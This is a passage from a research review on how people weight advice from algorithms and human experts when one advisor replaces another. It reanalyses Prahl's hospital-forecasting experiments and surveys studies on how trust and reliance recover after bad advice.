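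This was a reasonable precaution, but it left the study little chance of finding a short-lived preference. If the humanitarian forecasters had behaved exactly as Prahl describes, with gaps of 0.099 and 0.189 on the first two forecasts after the switch and none afterwards, the average gap over ten forecasts would have been only 0.029. The group that changed from doctor to program had 108 people, and the group that changed from program to doctor had 106. If their answers varied about as much as the hospital forecasters' did, a test of that average would detect the gap less than one time in five. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a brief preference, though it counts against a large and lasting one.

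In the first ten humanitarian forecasts, people gave the program and the doctor similar weight (p = 0.652), so the early preference was not found again there. The study's abstract says that people used automated advisors more "at the start" of the humanitarian task, but this probably refers to a comparison between tasks, in which humanitarian forecasters gave programs more weight (0.558) than hospital forecasters did (0.516). That comparison may not be limited to the start. Its degrees of freedom imply about 530 people, which is close to the number who had a program at any point, while only 345 had one in the first half.

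Replacement had a clearer effect on how people rated their advisors. In the humanitarian task, when a program replaced a doctor, participants rated the program's expertise 0.44 lower than the doctor's and the usefulness of its advice 0.32 lower. They also thought its way of thinking was much less like their own. When a doctor replaced a program, all three ratings rose, the first two only slightly. In the hospital task, the ratings of expertise and usefulness did not follow this pattern.

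*Out with the humans, in with the machines?* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2021) is the journal article about the study. Its abstract lists the use of advice among the outcomes but gives results only for ratings and emotions. When a machine replaced a human advisor, people felt more negative emotions, felt less indebted to the advisor and blamed it more for mistakes than people who had only a machine or only a human. According to the dissertation, however, those comparison groups also received a new advisor with a new name halfway through, so the results compare types of replacement and don't show how replacing an advisor differs from keeping one.

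These ratings are poor evidence about the first few decisions. Participants rated the new advisor after all ten forecasts, two of which had come with bad advice. In the hospital experiment, neither ratings of advice quality nor emotions predicted how much people relied on the advice. Participants could have briefly relied more on a program and still rated it lower at the end.

### A second sample with justified advice

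The best evidence that the initial gap was more than chance comes from the dissertation's appendix. Prahl repeated the hospital task, except that each piece of advice came with a short reason. Some participants saw analytic reasons, such as "Data analysis suggests", and others saw intuitive ones, such as "A gut feeling leads me to suggest". Everyone switched advisors halfway through, from program to doctor or from doctor to program.

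On the first three forecasts after the switch, participants gave the program an average weight of 0.533 and the doctor 0.452 (p = 0.005). The gap was 0.081 (interval about 0.03 to 0.14), close to the 0.093 in the original experiment.

The degrees of freedom indicate that these were new participants, although Prahl also compared them with people from the original experiment. The analysis of the first three forecasts divided participants into four groups and had 325 error degrees of freedom, which implies 329 people. Separate analyses of those who started with a program and those who started with a doctor imply 167 and 162 people, which also total 329. Prahl seems to have included the original participants only to test whether giving a reason increased the use of advice, which it did not. Combining the two samples, weighted by precision, gives a gap of about 0.085 over the first three forecasts,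 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.13.

The gap itself is fairly secure for this task, but another laboratory might still fail to find it, since the same researcher collected both samples using the same graphs and forecasts. The reasons attached to the advice also differed, but they do not seem to have mattered much. Prahl found no significant evidence that the program's advantage depended on whether the reasons were analytic or intuitive (p = 0.318).

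The explanation for the gap remains as uncertain as before. Everyone in this sample changed type of advisor, so the extra data make the combined effect of the previous and new advisors more certain but don't separate the two. The first half doesn't provide a comparison unaffected by a previous advisor either, because Prahl reports only whether the type of reason changed the difference between program and doctor, not the difference itself.

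The appendix also has no results for single forecasts, but it compares the first six forecasts after the switch with the last four, when the advice had become unreliable. The weight participants gave to the program's advice fell by 0.142 between those periods, and the weight they gave to the doctor's fell by 0.073. The gap therefore narrowed by about 0.07. Because the comparison spans the first bad advice, these data do not show that the gap had begun to close while the advice was still good.

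### Later experiments

The 2021 article by Prahl and Van Swol has 31 citations in Scopus, a database of academic citations, but being cited doesn't mean a finding has been replicated. The experiments closest to Prahl's either don't replace the advisor or don't isolate what happens just after the replacement.

*Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022) had participants do calculations or recognise emotions with a partner described as an artificial intelligence, a human or a robot. Participants trusted the artificial intelligence more than the human on the first trial on which the partner was correct, but after an error, trust in the artificial intelligence fell more than trust in the human. Both differences were small. The result makes an initial preference for a new machine more plausible in general, but these were ratings of trust, and participants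 had no previous partner to compare with the current one.

A second experiment shows that a gap as small as Prahl's can easily depend on the method of calculation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 participants made forecasts in separate rounds with advice from a human expert or from one of two kinds of artificial intelligence. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds together, the enterprise system received 0.65 (interval 0.42 to 0.79) and the human expert 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71), with wide overlap between the intervals. When they instead calculated the weight of advice for each forecast, left out cases where the advice was close to the first estimate, and averaged the results, the order reversed, with 0.38 for the enterprise system and 0.44 for the human. Prahl's figures are also averages of weights calculated for each forecast, but they include the close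 cases. The two samples agree, but both rely on this method.

The experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* comes closer to a replacement. Participants saw medical images with advice on whether each showed a broken bone, and quickly agreed or disagreed. The label attributed the advice to an AI in some blocks and to other participants in others, so the same people switched between sources. The human source was a majority opinion, not a named expert, and agreement with a yes-or-no answer is a cruder measure than the weight of advice. But data like these could show whether people agree with the AI more often just after the label changes than when they start with it, a comparison missing from both of Prahl's samples.

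## How do the previous advisor and a run of good advice shape reliance on the new one?

On the eleventh forecast of Prahl's hospital task, the planner decides how far to follow a new program based on expectations, which the old advisor may have influenced. From the twelfth forecast on, the planner has also seen how the program's advice turned out. Explaining a preference for the program that fades within two or three forecasts therefore means explaining both why people favoured it at first and how so little experience could change their minds.

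### Contrast and carry-over

Prahl attributes both initial reliance on the new advisor and the reaction to its errors to contrast with the previous advisor. A planner who has just made ten forecasts with a doctor's advice still has a human advisor's qualities in mind, so the program's expected consistency stands out more than it would after another program.

The conditions of the experiment favored contrast. Participants had no time limit, so they had attention to spare for comparing advisors, and only the advisor changed at the switch. They also rated their first advisor in a questionnaire just before they met the second. Offices that replace a colleague with software don't usually ask for such a rating, so contrast may be weaker there.

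Contrast also affects judgments in job interviews. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites a 1972 study in which contrast with the two previous candidates explained up to 12% of the variation in a candidate's ratings. But interviewers can see how good the previous candidates were, whereas Prahl's doctor and program gave equally good advice, so any contrast between them had to come from people's general beliefs about doctors and programs.

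Prahl also offers a rival explanation, which we can call carry-over. People who had two programs in a row may have relied less on the second because the first one's mistakes had already broken their expectation that a program would be perfect. In that case, the first program lowered reliance on the second, and having had a doctor first did not raise it.

Both explanations imply that people will rely more on a program that follows a doctor than on one that follows another program. They differ on which of those two levels of reliance is unusual and on how much people will rely on a new doctor. In the table, "ordinary" means the reliance people would place on that type of advisor if it were their first.

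| Replacement | Early reliance if contrast is at work | Early reliance if errors carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor to program | Above ordinary | Ordinary |
| Program to program | Ordinary | Below ordinary |
| Doctor to doctor | Ordinary | Ordinary or slightly below |
| Program to doctor | Below ordinary | Ordinary |

Prahl's averages look more like a contrast effect. Compared with the first ten forecasts, when nobody had a previous advisor, people gave a program more weight when it replaced a doctor and about the same weight when it replaced another program. They gave a new doctor less weight after a program than after another doctor.

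However, these differences are small enough to be chance, and people who started with a doctor relied more on advice even before the switch. Adjusting for that earlier gap reduces the extra reliance on a program that replaced a doctor from 0.066 to about 0.02, and it reverses the difference between the two groups with new doctors. Very little difference is then left for either explanation to account for, at least over ten forecasts.

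The two explanations also lead to different predictions about how people react to bad advice from a new doctor. If contrast is at work, people should be more forgiving when the doctor replaced a program. If errors carry over, they should be more forgiving when the doctor replaced another doctor, because a second doctor's mistake should surprise them less than a first doctor's. On the forecast straight after the bad advice, reliance on the doctor fell by 0.076 among people whose previous advisor was a program and by 0.203 among those whose previous advisor was a doctor (p = 0.049). This favours contrast, but the difference disappeared when Prahl averaged the last four forecasts.

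People who had two programs reported slightly more negative emotions about the second, by 0.14 on a five-point scale. Prahl notes that this is another difficulty for carry-over, because people who already expected the second program to err should have been less upset by its mistakes. Prahl concludes that the data can't rule out either explanation.

### Does distrust spread from one system to another?

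Carry-over requires people to treat a second program as the same sort of thing as the first, and there is good evidence that they do. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 people, on failures in government services such as the allocation of benefits. People generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a group they don't belong to, whose members seem more alike than humans do.

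Misconduct by one AI may also reduce trust in others. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants who had seen one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. Participants who had seen a human behave harmfully also became more distrustful of humans in general, but to a lesser extent. Richardson and colleagues found a "one bad apple" effect with forecasting and classification algorithms, in which people were less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly.

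These results suggest that an advisor's mistakes should reduce reliance on its successor most when one program replaces another, and less when one doctor replaces another. But the results concern evaluations and willingness to use a system, so we can't use them to estimate how much two modest errors by OptiLytics would reduce the weight of advice for its successor.

When a program replaces a doctor, distrust of the doctor does not seem to carry over to the program, at least not strongly. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 of the participants judged a human expert who had support from an AI. The expert's failure lowered all three measures of trust in the human but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so this is only moderate evidence that people separate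 trust in the human from trust in the AI. The result also doesn't support the contrast explanation, because trust in the AI did not detectably rise when the human failed.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's opinion of an AI carries over from one task to the next. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. Each additional 10 points in their rating of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task went with a rating 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The AI system stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not measure carry-over to a new advisor.

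Most of the difference disappears even though the system is the same, so the task itself may matter a good deal. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) similarly found that students using a general-purpose AI agent set their trust for each task, not for the agent as a whole. They were most reluctant to trust it with an action that was irreversible and visible to other people. In Prahl's experiment the task stayed the same and the advisor changed, so we can't simply apply the figure of 3 to 4 points. A new program might inherit more of the old one's reputation because it does the same job, or less because it is a different program.

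### When the new advisor is an update of the old one

A replacement program is often a new version of its predecessor. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people who use a system many times build a mental model of where it is right and wrong, which helps them decide when to follow it. An update can make that model obsolete. Suppose the planner has learned that the program is good at glove orders and poor at staffing. A new version that is much better at staffing and slightly worse at gloves may be more accurate overall, yet the planner will keep accepting its glove figures and overruling its staffing figures. The paper therefore argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned to expect.

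People do not seem very alert to changes in a system's quality after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system even when an update had made it worse. It also reviews one by Pareek and colleagues in which simply announcing a model update helped restore trust after failures. These findings suggest that users carry their trust in a system over to the updated version but partly set aside their distrust.

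In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm can learn reduced this avoidance. Announcing an update could have the same effect, because it gives people a reason to think that the old errors no longer count.

Changes unrelated to accuracy can also matter, such as an update that alters a system's explanations. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) discusses cases where the explanations change but the decisions stay the same. According to *Assessing Policy Updates*, new explanations affect how accurate and consistent people think the system is.

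Prahl's second program, OperationAid, had a new name but almost the same description as the first, and the message about the switch didn't suggest that anyone had fixed the first program's faults. This may be close to the worst case for carry-over from the first program, and a hospital that introduced the second as a corrected version might see more reliance on it.

### How fast should good advice close the gap?

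Whatever people expect at the start, they can learn from the new advisor's record. A simple Bayesian model of this treats each piece of advice as either a success or a failure, and treats the starting expectation as if it were a record of earlier trials:

expected accuracy = (S × starting expectation + successes) ÷ (S + trials seen)

Here S is the number of trials that the starting expectation counts as. If a planner expects the program to be right 80% of the time and S is 10, the planner starts as if the program had already been right in eight of ten trials. Each good piece of advice adds one success and one trial, so after two the record is ten out of twelve and the expectation is 0.83.

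Biswas and colleagues used this formula as a benchmark. To estimate S, they asked participants before each task what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer. For example, if someone starts at 0.80 and says one correct answer would raise this to 0.82, they are treating the starting belief as worth nine trials, because (9 × 0.8 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.82. When participants' answers gave no coherent estimate, the researchers mostly assumed S was ten.

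Suppose the planner expects an accuracy of 0.8 from a program and 0.5 from a doctor, and both then give only good advice. The table compares firm expectations, which count as much as ten trials, with loose ones, which count as much as two.

| Good advice seen | Program (S = 10) | Doctor (S = 10) | Gap | Program (S = 2) | Doctor (S = 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
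| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

After two good trials, the gap is still 0.25 with firm starting expectations and 0.15 with loose ones. In general, if the starting expectations carry as much weight as S trials, the gap after n trials is S ÷ (S + n) of its original size. With smooth learning of this kind, the gap never closes completely, but it halves after S trials and falls to a tenth after nine times S. For it to fall to a tenth after only two trials, people's starting expectations would have to count for less than a quarter of one trial.

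Most of the narrowing comes from rising expectations of the doctor, who had more room to improve. Expectations of the program rise too, so this kind of learning can't explain a fall in reliance on a program whose advice stays good.

Equally good advice from two advisors can weaken or strengthen a preference for one of them, depending on which expectation people hold more firmly. If the planner's belief about programs carries as much weight as ten trials, but the belief about this particular doctor, a stranger, carries only as much as two, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.08 after two good trials and to 0.01 after five. If instead the planner is sure about doctors and unsure about the program, the gap grows at first, to 0.32 after one good trial.

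In Prahl's figures, the program's advantage nearly doubled on the second forecast after the switch and was gone on the third. Uncertainty about the program could explain the rise, but not the sudden disappearance. If reliance follows expected accuracy and both expectations are equally firm, the advantage should have fallen from 0.099 on the first forecast to between 0.05 and 0.08 on the third. Prahl's estimate for the third forecast is imprecise enough to be compatible with that range, so we don't need a special explanation for a sudden end to the preference until a larger experiment confirms that it happened.

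The formula also shows a weakness in the carry-over explanation. Prahl's second advisor gave good advice on eight forecasts out of ten. If the first program had the same record, a planner who had expected 80% accuracy would have had no reason to be disappointed. A planner who had expected 95%, with a belief worth ten trials, would have lowered that expectation to 87.5%, still well above the 50% in the example for a doctor. A program's errors can substantially lower expectations of its successor only if people start out expecting near-perfect accuracy or give failures more weight than the formula does.

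### How people learn about advisors

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but at only about half the Bayesian rate. At that rate, a gap of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.27 after two good trials if people's expectations were firm, and to about 0.22 if they were loose.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials behind this average and found that people did not change their stated belief on 67.3% of them. When people did change it, they moved about as far as the Bayesian benchmark. In these data, people seem to learn in occasional steps rather than steadily. The researchers caution that someone whose belief shifts from 71 to 72 may not bother to move the slider, and that selecting only the trials with movement makes the movement look larger.

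If two thirds of stated beliefs stay the same on any one trial, roughly 45% of people would report no change after two trials, and more if the same people tend not to change each time. A preference could not disappear from the whole group that quickly through such changes. The reanalysis found that beliefs changed more often when the outcome was further from what the person had expected, so good advice from a distrusted doctor should prompt a change more often than good advice from a trusted program.

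Older work on human advice suggests a faster process. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed opinions of advisors rapidly and revised them asymmetrically, so a good reputation was probably easier to lose than to gain. A few good forecasts will therefore do little to help a new advisor who starts at a disadvantage.

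*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, by Yang, Schemanske and Searle, found that an automated aid's wrong recommendations lowered people's trust more than its correct ones raised it. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Later, in each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before. They answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Correct recommendations raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

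At this rate, two correct recommendations would add fewer than four points out of 100, which would not close the gap if trust in a new doctor lagged well behind trust in a new program. The comparison is rough, because a trial in this experiment took about 13 seconds when people did it in person. Hospital forecasts took much longer and came with more detailed feedback, so each one may well teach people more.

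Losing more trust after a failure than is gained after a success is not necessarily a bias. The Bayesian model predicts this whenever expected accuracy is above 50%, and the ratio of the fall to the rise is the expected accuracy divided by one minus that accuracy. Someone who expects an aid to be right three times in four should react three times as strongly to a failure as to a success. When people's own answers were wrong both before and after the recommendation, trust fell by 4.2 points if the aid had been wrong and rose by 1.6 if it had been right. When their answers were right both times, trust fell by 3.7 and rose by 1.2. These ratios, 2.6 and 3.1, are about what we would expect from a sensible person using an aid of this quality, if a trust rating works like an estimate of accuracy.

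There is good evidence that experience with an advisor can overcome the effect of its label as human or algorithm. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies in which 1,351 people chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they did not know, with advice from a human and an algorithm that sometimes disagreed. Some algorithms recommended the lottery with the higher average payoff, and others the lottery that paid more on most occasions. Participants learned to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, steered them more towards the lottery that paid more on most occasions. This often overturned their initial preference for one source.

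People can be wrong to rely on an advisor just because its advice usually turns out well. Suppose an advisor recommends a lottery that pays $1 more than the alternative nine times in ten, and $20 less the tenth time. The advisor looks right 90% of the time, but anyone who follows the advice ends up an average of $1.10 worse off per choice. A program that makes many small improvements and one rare, serious mistake could gain a doctor's trust in the same way.

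These participants had both advisors at the same time and could compare them whenever their advice differed. The hospital planner has to compare the new advisor with a memory of the old one, which advised on different graphs, so the planner should learn more slowly.

### What changes the speed of learning?

Feedback is the most obvious influence, since people can't learn from outcomes they never see. Prahl's participants got feedback on the advisor whether or not they had taken the advice, but at work, what people find out often depends on what they decide. Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* describes a study in which people came to trust a machine more when they followed its recommendation and it proved correct. When they decided against any follow-up action, they sometimes never learned whether the machine had been right,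 and their trust didn't change.

An initial gap in trust could sustain itself. A planner who distrusts the new doctor and ignores the advice will gather less evidence about the doctor than about a program whose advice the planner follows. Trust in the program can then rise while trust in the doctor stays the same, even if both are equally good. Prahl makes the related point that feedback after each trial may have weakened automation bias sooner than it would weaken in an organisation where outcomes arrive late or not at all.

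Some feedback is more informative than other feedback. In the lottery studies, learning depended on how easily people could tell which advisor was better most of the time. Suppose a new advisor is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time. One success raises the probability that the advisor is good from 50% to 60%, whereas one failure lowers it to 20%. If the question is so easy that a good advisor would be right 99% of the time and a mediocre one 95%, a success raises the probability only to 51%. Someone who sees the new advisor get a run of easy forecasts right therefore learns almost nothing about how it will do on hard ones.

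People may misjudge which questions are easy for a machine. An economics abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They therefore concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. A program whose first forecast correctly interprets a confusing graph could gain more trust than it deserves, and lose it just as quickly by misreading a simple one. The order of easy and hard forecasts could then affect how long a preference for the program seemed to last. Prahl reduced this problem by using several random orders.

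The judge's own accuracy matters for a similar reason. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it had corrected a person's mistake, but by only 1.2 when the person had already been right. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to people comparing the aid's performance with their own, which they treat as a departure from rational judgment. The difference may be partly reasonable, because the questions people got right were probably easier, so correct advice on them is weaker evidence of the aid's ability. People's reaction to wrong advice is harder to justify, because trust fell by 5.0 points when the aid talked them out of a correct answer and by 3.7 when they kept to it, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

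Prahl held part of this constant by computing each piece of advice from the participant's own forecast. Good advice was always better than that forecast by the same percentage, so nobody got an unusually good or bad advisor by luck. But people don't all learn the same amount from the same percentage improvement. If advice halves the error, a planner who was eight points off sees the advisor miss by four, which is hard to overlook. A planner who was one point off sees a miss of half a point and may reasonably conclude that they didn't need an advisor. Good forecasters would then keep their initial expectations for longer, and an average over all participants would mix their slow learning with the faster learning of people who needed the help.

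## How quickly does reliance recover after bad advice?

After bad advice, people usually rely less on the advisor for at least the next decision. Researchers have reported results from full recovery by the next round to no recovery in 300 trials. Much of this range comes from differences in what they measured. Some of the experiments can't show recovery because the researchers didn't measure how much people relied on the advisor before the error.

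### Do people stop using a program after one mistake?

In an experiment published in 2017, Prahl and Van Swol had people make fourteen forecasts for a hospital's operating rooms, with advice from either a computer system or a person experienced in operating room management. Partway through, the advisor gave bad advice. A 2016 press release, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor*, says this happened on the seventh forecast, and that participants rapidly abandoned the computer and "did not use the advice on subsequent trials". In it, Prahl warns that one error is enough to make people lose trust in automation and stop using it.

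The abstract of the journal article supports a weaker claim, that use of the automated advice fell significantly more than use of the human advice. Because this compares only the declines, people may still have taken a good deal of the automated advice.

In Prahl's later hospital experiment, which used a similar task, people as a group still gave some weight to a program that had replaced a doctor after it first gave bad advice. On the next forecast, that weight was 0.274 below its average over the previous six forecasts. The published averages imply a fall from about 0.61 to about 0.34. Some individuals may have stopped using the program, since the average would fall this far if 45% of people did so and the rest carried on as before.

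The same figures suggest that people regained roughly two thirds of their lost reliance on the program. They gave its advice an average of 0.139 less weight over the last four forecasts than over the first six. This shortfall was 0.274 on the first of those four, so it must have averaged about 0.09 on the other three. For a program that had replaced another program, the shortfall fell from 0.114 to about 0.06.

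These recoveries are incomplete, possibly because the program gave bad advice a second time, on the eighth forecast. Reliance may have returned to normal on that forecast, before anyone knew that the advice was bad, and then fallen again for the last two. Prahl acknowledges that the design limited the study of recovery, because the two pieces of bad advice came almost in succession and few forecasts followed. Everyone in the experiment received the bad advice, so we also can't tell how reliance would have changed without it.

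### When does a rise in reliance count as recovery?

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), allowed more time after the error. Their participants played flood protection managers who had to forecast a river's water level to decide how high to stack sandbags. In each of ten rounds, they made a forecast, saw the advisor's forecast, made a final one and then learned the true level. They lost 50 tokens for every centimetre of error, and the tokens they kept determined their bonus.

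The advice in the first round was bad, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. All the later advice was good. The 87 participants in the analysis saw the same numerical advice, but 42 believed it came from an algorithm and 45 believed it came from a human expert.

Leffrang and colleagues expected reliance on the algorithm to fall further after the error than reliance on the human advisor, and then recover faster. The table shows the change in weight of advice in the algorithm group minus the change in the human group, adjusted for age and gender. The second column of results is also adjusted for what participants expected of the advisor beforehand. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

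| Period | Algorithm minus human | Also adjusted for expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 to round 2 | 0.007 (−0.27 to 0.28) | −0.076 (−0.34 to 0.19) |
| Round 2 to round 10 | 0.275 (−0.02 to 0.57) | 0.315 (0.01 to 0.62) |

The first row shows no sign that the error made people more averse to the algorithm than to the human just afterward. However, the intervals are so wide that reliance on the algorithm could have fallen by 0.2 more than reliance on the human. In Prahl's experiment, reliance fell by about that much more for a program that had replaced a doctor than for a doctor who had replaced a program, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

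The second row supports the expectation that use of the algorithm's advice would rise more over time. Leffrang and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. The first estimate is significant only at the looser threshold (p ≈ 0.07), while the second is significant at both (p ≈ 0.04). If the result is right, the preference for the algorithm grew with good advice rather than fading after two or three decisions.

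But the later rise doesn't show that reliance recovered, because the error came in round 1 and there was no earlier round to compare with. The weight people gave the advice in round 1 can't serve as a baseline, even though they gave it before learning that the advice was bad. They had no experience of the advisor yet, and the advice they were weighing was the bad advice itself. They also had a graph of past water levels, so some may have noticed that the number looked wrong and discounted it. If so, reliance was already low in round 1, and comparing it with round 2 would understate how much the error reduced reliance. The later rise could simply reflect what people learned from eight rounds of good advice, and it might have been just as large if the first advice had been good.

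Another problem is that Leffrang and colleagues calculated the weight of advice with a formula that ignores the direction in which people moved their estimates. Suppose a planner starts with an estimate of 50, sees advice of 60 from a program that has just been badly wrong, and revises the estimate to 45. The usual formula gives a weight of −0.5, but theirs gives +0.5, so a planner who deliberately moves away from the advice appears to follow it halfway. This could make a loss of reliance just after the error look smaller than it was.

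The experiment is not a good test of the perfect automation schema either, because participants don't seem to have expected more of the algorithm. Before the first round, they rated the usefulness of the advice and their attitude toward using it, and Leffrang and colleagues saw no obvious differences between the groups.

To measure recovery, researchers need to know how much people relied on the advice before the error, preferably once they had already received some good advice. They also need a comparison group that saw no error. Suppose planners give a program's advice a weight of 0.50 before an error, 0.30 just after it and 0.50 again three forecasts later. They have returned to their earlier level, but if other planners who saw only good advice raised the weight from 0.50 to 0.60 over the same forecasts, the error is still lowering the first group's weight by 0.10.

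Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, measured trust before and after bad advice and included a comparison group, but they used trust ratings and did not measure the use of advice. In their second experiment, 294 people in South Korea went through three rounds of simulated investment advice and rated their trust on a seven-point scale in each round. Everyone received accurate advice in the first round. In the second, about two thirds received a wrong recommendation and saw their fund lose money. Half of these people then read a short explanation of the error's cause and the system's limits.

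The error lowered trust by nearly a point in the second round, compared with accurate advice. By the third round, trust in all three groups was above its starting level.

| Advice in round 2 | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.60 | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Wrong, then explained | 4.50 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, not explained | 4.55 | 4.73 | 0.18 |

On average, trust was therefore back to its earlier level after one more round, with or without an explanation. The group that received an explanation finished significantly above its starting level, but this isn't evidence that the error and its explanation strengthened trust, because trust rose slightly more among people who never saw an error. People who saw an unexplained error were still about 0.10 short of those who saw none, a small gap that could easily be chance.

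Han and Ko also report that people who read the explanation recovered significantly more, but this is hard to reconcile with their averages. The two groups that saw the error started within 0.05 points of each other and finished within 0.02, so almost all of the difference in recovery must come from their second-round ratings. According to the procedure, participants gave those ratings before the explanation appeared. The group that read the explanation may have happened to react more strongly to the error, and so had more to recover.

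People trusted the automated advisor more overall than the human one, but their trust in both changed in a similar way over time. This similarity counts against the perfect automation schema.

A robot experiment that also measured trust before the problem found a slower recovery and a clearer benefit from explanations. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants gave nine short trust ratings, and the robot did something to damage their trust after the fourth. Ratings then fell significantly whether or not the robot explained itself. By the ninth rating, the fifth after the damage, people who had heard an explanation were nearly back to their earlier level, averaging 7.89, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.86). People who had heard no explanation averaged 6.21 and were still significantly below their earlier level (p = 0.009).

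### Single faults and long unreliable periods

In 1992, Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurization plant who could run parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Trust rose as operators gained experience with the plant, fell when a fault occurred and recovered soon afterwards. Lee and Moray used time series analysis to build a "trust transfer function", which describes how trust changes over time in response to events in the plant. Researchers can use such a model to estimate how long a fault continues to lower trust after the plant is working normally again.

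They also concluded that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the controllers against their confidence in their own ability. Reliance might therefore return later than trust, or not at all. An operator who takes over after a fault gets practice at running the plant by hand, and may be confident enough to continue without the controllers by the time trust in them has recovered. Reliance can also return before trust does, if an operator who still distrusts the controllers does badly by hand and switches back to them. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence, and their choices of control, in four experiments with a plant of this kind.

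Trust did not recover in an experiment reported by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Participants saw a recommendation from an automated aid, then decided whether an image contained more blue or more orange. The task was very hard because the colours were split 51 to 49 and the image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. For one group, the aid was right on 50% of the first 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points in each block of 50, until it was right every time in the last block. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and in this group it fell steadily over all 300 trials.

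In a second experiment, another group started with an aid that was right on 70% of trials and became perfect by the fourth block. This group's trust rose over those four blocks, then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough. The comparison supports this advice, but less strongly than a single randomised experiment with both groups would have. The researchers recruited the second group later, and it was less trusting than the first during the opening block, even though its aid was better.

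Several differences could explain why trust recovered in Lee and Moray's plant but not in this experiment. The most obvious is the length of the bad period. An isolated fault in a system that usually works looks like an exception. The colour aid gave no useful information for the first 50 trials and was still wrong on 40% of the next 50, so participants had no earlier trust based on experience to recover. They gave their only earlier rating before they had used the aid.

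Slow learning from a poor record can't be the whole explanation, though. Someone who judged the aid by its whole record would have seen it improve from 50% correct after the first block to 75% after the last, so their trust should have risen, if only gradually.

The lack of feedback probably matters more. Participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right. According to a blog post by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the research took place, people who decided early that the aid was useless would have become less and less likely to check it, so they would not have known it was improving.

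Even people who kept checking the aid's advice against their own judgment would have had little evidence that it had improved. Suppose a participant is right on 70% of trials without help, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. The two would agree on 50% of trials when the aid is guessing and 70% when it is perfect. A participant who counts every disagreement as the aid's mistake would therefore think a perfect aid was wrong on 30% of trials. Their trust could continue to fall if they had expected fewer errors.

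Feedback also mattered in the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). People had repeated conversations with an AI advisor and adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when they were explicitly told the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every previous trial persuaded people as much as one that had always been right. Reliance never falls in such a case, so there is no recovery to measure. Someone who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject and never learns whether the answer was right may also keep relying on it after bad advice.

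The third difference is that Rittenberg and colleagues measured only rated trust, not reliance. They couldn't calculate a weight of advice because participants saw the recommendation before forming their own answer. But participants' own accuracy improved as the aid improved from 50% to 100%. The researchers take this as a sign that people were following the aid on at least some trials, which counts against the blog post's suggestion that participants had stopped considering its recommendations. Reliance may have recovered while the trust ratings continued to fall.

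Trust and reliance also showed different patterns in an experiment that students presented at a Berlin University Alliance conference in 2025, in which an AI made its error either early or late. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy when the error came early, perhaps because trust then had time to recover, but the weight they gave to its advice did not differ significantly between the two groups. The students suggest that many participants may not have noticed the errors, so this is only weak evidence that reliance recovers differently from trust.

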